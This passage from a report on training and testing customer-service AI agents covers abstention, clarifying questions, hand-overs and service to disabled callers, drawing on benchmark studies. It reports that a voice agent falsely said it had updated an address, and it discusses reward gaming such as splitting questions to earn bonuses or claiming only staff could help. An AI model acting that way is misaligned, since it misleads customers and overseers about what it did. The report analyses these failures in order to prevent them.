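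| The same, minus 0.2 for a hand-over | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 point for a correct result, minus 3 for a wrong one | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first scoring favours finishing even when the agent will probably be wrong. The second, which resembles a target for keeping hand-overs low, favours finishing even when the agent is certain to fail. Only the third favours handing over the doubtful case and finishing the other one.

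To make an answer worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty for a mistake has to be t / (1 − t). An agent with a probability p of being right then expects:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A 90 per cent threshold needs a penalty of 9, and a 75 per cent threshold a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). This is Chow's rule again, and a penalty of 3 corresponds to the costs in the bank-card example.

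Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each test question. They consider it impractical to base the penalties in general tests on real harm, because harm depends on the application and the users. A bank that trains an agent for one telephone line can at least estimate that harm.

The penalty works only if wrong results are scored as wrong, so a bank can't rely on records that count every silent call as correctly closed.

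Guessing can still be useful where mistakes are easy to catch. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, says it can be worth attempting a new software feature even if the attempt might not work. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a bank can't as easily retrieve a card it has posted to the wrong address.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain that it can't calculate the dose. Other questions rested on false premises, concerned recent events or had no known answer.

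To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, when they should have. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models think for longer, it answered more questions correctly but was no better, or was worse, at abstaining.

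Another comparison used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Learning from example answers and human preferences generally improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers caused the decline. The result fits the argument about scoring but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did not vary the reward.

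The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't. If agents have the same fault, part of training them is getting them to act on doubts they already have.

An instruction describing when to abstain also helped, without causing many needless abstentions. The scores are approximate, because a small language model judged the answers and was right in 88 per cent of the cases that people checked. The study tested GPT-4o, o1 and other models from that period, so it is better evidence about the effect of a training method than about current agents.

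### HiL-Bench: noticing a gap and asking about it

Abstaining from a question is simpler than noticing partway through a task that something is missing and asking the right person for it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the second skill with 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. The researchers at the data company Scale AI took tasks that leading models could already do and had trained annotators put three to five information gaps in each.

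About 42 per cent of the 1,131 gaps were missing facts. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop had to be. Another 36 per cent were ambiguous requests, such as a search for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The rest were contradictions. For example, one request was for statistics on schools in northern California but named schools in southern California.

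The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions through a tool called ask_human. A fixed language model compared each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targeted one of them, the agent received the missing information. If the question was irrelevant or too broad, the agent received the reply "irrelevant question".

Annotators chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching. Without the tool, the models used to check the tasks could pass them no more than 5 per cent of the time. Many gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had just the written request.

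The main measure of asking is Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved / all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent, giving an Ask-F1 of 14.5 per cent.

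The next table gives the results for the database tasks. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
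| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On the coding tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that extensive knowledge of ordinary software practice led the models to fill the gaps with common defaults. A bank's agent could make the same mistake when a caller's request sounds like thousands of others.

The pass rates understate the models' ability to ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 41 per cent of attempts. Recall better measures whether a model noticed that something was missing. By that measure, the two GPT models missed more than three quarters of the gaps in the database tasks.

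*HiL-Bench*, a summary by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 had nobody to ask, it recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 9 of 20 failures (45 per cent) on database tasks. With the ask_human tool available, it still did so in 8 of 20. The samples are small, but the results match the finding that reasoning models can express doubt and then ignore it.

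### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. A model that found three of four gaps with three targeted questions and one irrelevant one would score 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55.

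The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. The table gives the Ask-F1 scores from *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale AI's website.

| New tasks | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% |

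When the model was trained on the same kind of task it was tested on, its pass rate rose from 11 to 24 per cent on database tasks and from 1 to 7 per cent on coding tasks. With 30 test tasks, those gains amount to about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks, so their exact size is uncertain. Training on the other kind of task brought less than half the improvement, but the fact that it helped at all suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

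HiL-Bench shows that a model can learn to ask more and better questions, but not that it would notice a caller who needs more time. All the missing information concerned tasks, not people, and the simulated colleague always knew the answer, replied at once and never tired of questions. A bank customer may need four minutes to type a reply, may not know why a form rejects their name, or may be unable to hear the question.

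### Where models stood in late 2026

Instructions can produce some of the same improvement without further training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with a simpler tool for asking. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from passing 7 to 53 per cent of tasks, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3 to 15 per cent. Codex responded well to strong warnings that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a ban on inferring answers from existing code. An operator that changes models may therefore have to rewrite its instructions about asking.

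Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking on 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for GPT-5.3 Codex. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper, where Opus 4.6 had a combined pass rate of 24 per cent. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the test, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

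Models still differ greatly in how readily they guess at facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answered the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was only 46. This implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70 per cent.

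A model can have a high rate without getting most of its answers wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 got only about 22 of every 100 questions wrong. A model that answered just 40 of every 100 correctly and had a rate of 4 per cent would get two or three wrong. That model would be safer for a bank that can pass unanswered questions to staff, while Claude Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who can check the answers.

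A model with a low guessing rate doesn't necessarily ask good questions either. Gemini 4 Argon scored 62.0 on HiL-Bench, behind nine other models, though it ran at different effort settings in the two tests. A model can abstain from a factual question just by saying that it doesn't know, but to help a caller whom the procedure doesn't fit, it also has to work out what is missing and who can supply it.

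### A proposed training recipe

The studies above suggest a way to train agents to handle people whom the default procedure does not fit, but none of the studies tested it.

The agent would train on pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user needs. In one pair, both customers have lost a bank card, know the passphrase and want a replacement. One answers the first prompt at once, and the other needs 40 seconds to answer through a speech-generating device. The agent gets only the information it would have on a real call, so in the second conversation it has to respond to the silence.

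Some pairs should contain a difference that doesn't matter. A deaf customer who is already using text chat and asks for a new card needs the same service as anyone else, and questions about deafness would only waste their time. Other pairs should include an impostor who asks for more time but doesn't know the passphrase. The agent should give the impostor more time but refuse to issue the card.

Training can't help the agent tell the two conversations apart if they look identical to it. To accommodate someone like the applicant whose medication slows their reading, the operator has to change the procedure for everyone.

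The agent would receive points as follows:

- 1 point if the person gets the result they came for by any approved route
- 1 point for handing over a case that only staff could resolve, with a complete note
- minus 0.5 for handing over a case the agent could have resolved
- minus 3 for a wrong result, or for ending the conversation when another route or a hand-over was available
- 0.1 for the first question that reveals a need, and minus 0.1 for each question that changes nothing

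A hand-over at the customer's request should never count as needless. Otherwise, training would encourage the agent to talk people out of speaking to a human.

If the agent has a probability p of resolving a case and only staff can resolve the rest, then with these numbers acting is the better choice when p is at least 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent threshold in the bank-card example. An operator with different costs should choose different numbers.

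Pairs are used because unusual callers are rare. Suppose 1 caller in 200 needs more time and the agent cuts that person off unless it asks. The table shows the average score for three ways of behaving.

| Behaviour | Paired conversations | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ask everyone | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ask only after a sign of difficulty | 1.05 | 1.00 |

On ordinary calls, asking after a sign of difficulty improves the average score by only 0.02 over never asking, and an agent in training could easily fail to learn from so small a difference. In the pairs, the improvement is 2.05. Never asking also scores higher than asking everyone on ordinary calls, but lower in the pairs.

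Disabled people should help write the conversations, and the developer should pay them. Someone who uses a speech-generating device knows how long a reply takes, which phrases are already stored on the device and which offers of help are annoying. Several people should write about each need, because people with the same impairment often want different things. The conversations should also cover cases unrelated to disability where the procedure doesn't fit the customer, such as someone who has only one name or whose card account is closed.

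Trinh and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with only 120 tasks, so a few hundred good pairs might be enough to start with. But what the model learned from one of their two kinds of task only partly carried over to the other, which is a reason to include many kinds of need instead of many examples of one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a model to compare the downsides of acting and escalating. Similar training could supplement the pairs if it also covered cases with no accuracy figure.

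### How the training could go wrong

An agent trained only on pairs might behave as if half of all callers needed something unusual. It would then ask too many questions, which is especially hard on people who take a long time to reply. Developers can reduce this risk by adding many ordinary calls to the training data and checking, before release, how often the agent asks questions.

The reward in HiL-Bench would encourage too many questions for this purpose. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 points, plus 0.25 for increasing the share of gaps found, while a bad question subtracts only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new gap. That may be reasonable when a colleague at a keyboard is answering, but for a customer who types two words a minute, five wasted questions for each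 useful one could be worse than waiting for staff.

Stereotyped training examples are another danger. A language model can write thousands of conversations, but it may give every deaf customer the same needs or, like one of the models in *AccessEval*, suggest Braille to people with hearing impairments. If every slow speaker in the training data wants a keypad, the agent may learn to offer one without asking. It would also learn little about real delays from simulated callers who always reply promptly and clearly. Disabled reviewers should therefore check the examples before training and the agent's replies afterward.

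An agent can also learn to earn points without helping anyone. The reward in HiL-Bench did not depend on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent could have collected every point by asking good questions and ignoring the answers. Pass rates rose, so this did not happen much in that experiment. In customer service, an agent might split one useful question into five to earn five bonuses, which is why the proposal rewards only the first. It might also hand over a difficult case and claim that only staff could resolve it.

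The scoring should therefore rely on facts the agent can't alter. In training, the developer knows what the caller needed and can check whether the right card went to the right address. On real calls, the bank can check its records and ask the customer, through a channel they can use, whether the route worked. If another language model scores the conversation, the agent may learn to write "I've made sure this works for you" instead of checking whether it does.

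## Testing agents on people the procedure does not fit

A bank that has trained its agent to ask, adapt and hand over still has to test whether it does so for the callers who need it. Those callers are few, and many leave no record. Tests usually use language models to play the customer, and these are a poor substitute for real people. An agent can therefore score well and still fail most of the people its procedure does not fit.

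### What an average hides

Suppose the default procedure suits 98 per cent of a bank's callers, and 90 per cent of them get what they called for. Among the other 2 per cent, only 40 per cent do. The overall success rate is:

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89%

The overall rate would be 90 per cent if the agent served the small group as well as everybody else, and would still be 88.2 per cent if it failed everyone in that group. In a test with 1,000 randomly chosen callers, chance alone can move the result by about two points either way, which is more than this 1.8-point difference.

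The bank therefore has to measure the small group separately. If a share p of the group succeeds and the test includes n of its members, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 0.4, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires a sample of 93 people from the group. Only one caller in 50 belongs to it, so the bank would have to test about 4,650 random callers to find that many.

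Recruiting members of the group directly is much cheaper, but the bank must then weight the results to get the overall rate. If it tested 93 people from the small group and 93 others, the plain average would be 65 per cent, which is neither group's rate nor the overall rate. The small group is also mixed, so if the bank wants separate figures for people who use speech-generating devices and people with one name, it needs about 93 of each.

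### People missing from the records

Customers who give up never reach the satisfaction survey. Suppose the agent fails 120 of 200 callers in the small group, and 100 of them hang up before the survey starts. If everyone else answers, the survey records 80 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent.

Some callers who stay on the line can't answer either. Steenhout points out that a telephone survey may time out before a customer presses a number, and an online one may begin with a visual puzzle to prove the visitor is human. Other customers get someone else to call for them, so the bank never learns that they couldn't make the call themselves.

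Steenhout recommends putting an accessible survey on every support channel, counting calls that end before anyone picks up, and recording calls that end without help. To hear from people who never call, a company can put a feedback link beside its telephone number and ask disability organisations to share it. The link is a good way to discover barriers but not to measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many people had the same trouble and didn't write in.

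### Real customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people for 18 of its retail tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. Participants typed their requests to an agent running on GPT-4o. A conversation counted as a success only if the shop's database ended up exactly as the task required and the agent had given the customer all the necessary information.

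The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. The American groups consisted of white people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

| Age | Success, SAE speakers | Success, AAVE speakers | Gap in points |
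|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, success ranged from 43.5 per cent in Kenya to 46.2 per cent in India, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

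The agent was especially likely to take the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong item for an exchange, when the customer spoke AAVE. It did so in 39.0 per cent of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2 per cent with SAE speakers. A customer may not discover such a mistake until the parcel arrives.

The overall gap is strong evidence that this agent served one group worse, but the size of the gap among older people is much less certain. With 88 conversations from 22 people doing four tasks each, the true gap at 55 and over could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 31 points, and the range is wider if one person's conversations tend to turn out alike. Race and dialect also coincided in these groups, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences in how people approached the tasks. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer agents may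 do better with everyone, but the study can't show whether the gap has closed.

### How well simulated customers predict real results

Seshadri and colleagues also asked whether a test with simulated customers would have predicted these results. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from no successes in five runs to five. Their calibration measure compares the success rates with simulated and real customers at each level:

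E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with real people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars make overestimates and underestimates count equally. A result of zero would mean the simulation predicted the human success rates perfectly.

On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the Americans. On tasks where its success rate with simulated customers was 60 per cent, its rate with the Americans was 39.0 per cent. These errors of 30.8 and 21.0 points average 25.9. Over all six levels, the average error, E, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

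An overall average would have hidden the first of these errors. The agent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 50.6 per cent with SAE speakers, because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and the differences nearly cancelled out.

Some of the measured error is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so a few tasks at the hardest level may have failed every run by chance. Random variation also raises the measured error for small groups, such as the 22 older AAVE speakers, who had only about 15 conversations per level, because the formula counts every difference as positive. The comparison between 11.7 and 20.3 is more reliable because it draws on hundreds of conversations in each group and uses the same simulated scores for both.

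### What simulated users got wrong

When GPT-4o played the customer, it used polite phrases such as "please", "thank you" or "sorry" in 39 per cent of its turns, compared with 20 per cent for human customers. Its turns also included questions about twice as often.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and held the agent responsible for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 per cent of those with people. They attributed most failures with people to the customer, who had been ambiguous, misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. An operator shouldn't dismiss these failures as the customer's fault, because real customers will do the same things and much of the agent's job is to cope with them.

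*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, while people gave it in pieces. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, but the simulators tried something else without objecting. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

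These differences matter a great deal when the procedure doesn't fit the person. If a simulated customer begins with "I use a speech-generating device and need a minute for each reply," the test measures whether the agent can follow a clear request. It doesn't measure whether the agent would have noticed the need without being told, which is the hardest part of its job.

Describing the customer in more detail doesn't reliably improve a simulation. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator an Indian name and home city, its predictions improved by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city made them 8.6 points worse for Kenyan participants. Telling a model to act like someone with a speech impairment therefore may not produce a realistic caller.

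The success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. The same agent had a success rate of 67.0 per cent on the full set of 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. An operator who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Voices, noise and newer scores

The τ-Voice test described earlier lets an operator compare speech with text on the same tasks. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of them in text, while the best voice agent of early 2026 completed only about half, even with clean audio. On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added noise, accents and ordinary conversational interruptions one at a time.

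| Retail calls completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

A bank that compared voice agents on clean audio would find xAI's slightly better than Google's, but Google's was ahead by 14 points for callers with varied accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) likewise recommends judging voice systems on a profile of abilities instead of one combined score.

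Many calls failed at the identity check because the agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter. In one call, the agent said it had updated the shipping address but had changed nothing. A caller who believed it might have given the agent a good rating.

The simulated callers had synthetic accents, perfect memories and more patience than real people. None had a speech impairment, and the test limited calls to 20 minutes. Someone who types two words a minute could type only 40 words in that time, so the test's own default procedure doesn't fit some customers.

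Voice agents have improved quickly since then. In Ray and colleagues' later ranking, the best score rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1 at 79.9 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra at 74.5 per cent (from a single trial) and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6 per cent.

Scores from different rankings aren't interchangeable. The xAI model that scored 67 per cent in April got 52.1 per cent from Artificial Analysis, according to besthub.dev's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. The Chinese version of Artificial Analysis' ranking, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, says the GPT-Live models received extra instructions and a different simulated caller. The newer scores are also averages over all callers, so they don't show whether the accent gaps have closed.

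Bogavelli's *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026) covers six voice systems and 213 business scenarios in nine languages. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026) reports that accuracy in other languages was on average 17 points lower than in English. The gap was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

### When judges disagree about a hand-over

Hand-overs to staff are particularly hard for an automated test to judge. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to judge conversations with agents for a shop and a phone company. In some of the phone company's cases, the customer's SIM card was locked and only staff could unlock it, so a hand-over was the right result. Yet each judge, given the same instructions, counted the hand-over as a success in one conversation and as a failure in a very similar one.

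Purwar and Choudhary rewrote the instructions to say that a locked SIM requires a human. That settled two of the inconsistent cases but left three. GPT-5 was generally a more lenient grader than GPT-4.1. It accepted most hand-overs on the grounds that the agent had tried everything, including some that should have counted as failures, and the success rates it gave were up to 17 points higher. Agents hand over mostly difficult cases, so these grading errors distort the results most for the people the procedure doesn't fit.

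The judges' ratings differed even more for clarifying questions. In one set of retail conversations, GPT-4.1 rated 97 per cent of the agent's clarifying questions as necessary, while GPT-5 rated 25 per cent as necessary. A developer who used those conversations to train an agent, rewarding it for necessary questions, could get very different agents depending on which model was the judge.

Comparing the agent's actions with a fixed list avoids the judge's inconsistency but can penalise an agent for sensibly departing from the list. In one of Purwar and Choudhary's examples, the customer decided early not to exchange a product, so the agent never looked it up. The test still marked the conversation as a failure because the lookup was on the list. A bank's test that required a passphrase check would likewise fail an agent that correctly accepted a keypad code.

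Tests are better if they check the result and any forbidden actions, and count several routes as correct. Zhou and colleagues' survey also let participants say that policy had prevented the result and the agent had explained this correctly, which is different from the agent failing. The operator should count these two outcomes separately but not call the first a success, because the customer may get no refund in either case.

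### Harms that filters miss

An agent can complete a task and still treat the customer badly. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 on 175 prompts about disability, of which 81 were ordinary requests and 94 were designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one harmful answer, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a model answered a Deaf person's question about careers with a list of jobs that Deaf people can have.

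Four annotators, who between them had lived experience of several kinds of disability, judged the 525 answers, with two annotators judging each answer. A fifth person settled the 143 disagreements. They found 23.6 per cent of all the answers harmful. Even among answers to ordinary requests, 13.9 per cent were harmful.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1 per cent of the harmful answers, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2 per cent. Such filters mainly detect insults, threats and similar content, so they can miss stereotypes, pity and dangerous advice that are politely worded.

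The harm rates don't apply directly to a bank, because the prompts targeted likely weak spots and the models are now old. Some categories had only ten prompts, and the research team had no direct experience of deafness. The annotators often disagreed about which answers showed pity or ignored a relevant disability. But the filters missed so much that an operator shouldn't rely on them. Disabled people should read a sample of the agent's conversations, including successful ones.

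### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal. It combines parts of these studies, none of which tried it as a whole.

Each participant would make the same kind of request twice, once by a route that suits them and once by the default procedure, in random order. A customer who uses a speech-generating device might use text chat to replace one test card and the voice line to replace another. A comparison group of people who speak easily would also do both tasks, because chat may be easier for everyone.

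Suppose the device users succeed 85 per cent of the time by chat and 40 per cent by voice, while the comparison group succeeds 92 per cent of the time by chat and 90 per cent by voice. The device users do 45 points worse by voice and the comparison group does 2 points worse, so the misfit accounts for about 43 points. For needs that depend on the record rather than the person, such as having only one name, the bank can vary the test account instead.

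Before the first call, experienced staff and disabled advisers should write down which results are acceptable for each task, which routes the bank has approved and whether the case needs staff. This leaves the judge, human or automated, far less to interpret. Some tasks should require a hand-over to staff, others should look difficult but have a solution the agent can reach, and a few should involve an impostor.

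Participants should get their full payment even if they stop early. Otherwise they may put up with delays that would make a real customer hang up, and the test will underestimate abandonment.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Success | People who got the result they came for, out of everyone who started |
| Time | Minutes from first contact to result, including any wait for staff |
| Forced standard path | Conversations where the agent repeated a failed step or ended the call although a better option was available, out of those where the procedure didn't fit |
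| Missed hand-over | Cases the agent kept, out of those that needed staff |
| Needless hand-over | Cases the agent could have resolved, out of those it handed over without the customer asking |
| Abandonment | People who left before getting a result or a definite next step, out of everyone who started |

The operator should report these measures separately for each group. Along with the times, it should report how many people never got a result, because times that leave these people out can make a bad service look fast. It can also score the agent's questions with Ask-F1 and separately count the minutes customers spent answering them.

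Several calls from one person give less information than the same number from different people. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, four calls from each of 45 people give about the same precision as one call from each of 93. Much smaller tests can still find barriers. A test with ten participants has a 98 per cent chance of encountering a barrier that stops one person in three, and a 65 per cent chance of encountering one that stops one in ten.

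Simulated customers are useful between rounds of testing with people. With a participant's permission, an operator can replay their recorded pauses after every change to the agent to check that an old failure hasn't returned.

### Scoring one call

In this invented call, the bank has changed its voice agent to offer more time after two silences. The customer uses a speech-generating device and knows the passphrase. The customer has also set up a numeric code, which the bank accepts on the keypad.

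| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent asks for the passphrase |
| 0:16 | After two silences, the agent offers more time at the press of a key, and the customer presses one |
| 0:55 | The device speaks the correct passphrase, but the agent mishears and rejects it |
| 1:05 | The agent asks for the passphrase again without mentioning the keypad code |
| 1:50 | The agent mishears the second answer too |
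| 2:00 | The agent freezes the card and transfers the customer to the telephone queue |
| 8:00 | The customer, still waiting, hangs up |

The call failed because the customer still had no new card after eight minutes. The agent's offer of more time was useful. The forced standard path began at 1:05, when the agent repeated a failed step although an approved route was available. The customer had pressed a key less than a minute earlier, so the agent had evidence that they could use that route.

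The case didn't need staff, so the agent did not miss a hand-over, and the transfer at 2:00 counts as needless. The transfer was still better than hanging up, and the freeze protected the customer's money. If the bank penalised needless hand-overs but ignored forced standard paths, it would encourage the agent to ask for the passphrase a third time. The customer's departure at 8:00 counts as abandonment.

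The bank's ordinary records might show a two-minute call, a frozen card and a completed transfer, with the hang-up attributed to the staff queue. In the matched task, the same customer replaces a card by text chat in five minutes. The bank can conclude that the voice line was the obstacle in this case. Based on the timeline, the first change to try is offering the keypad code as soon as the agent rejects a spoken answer.
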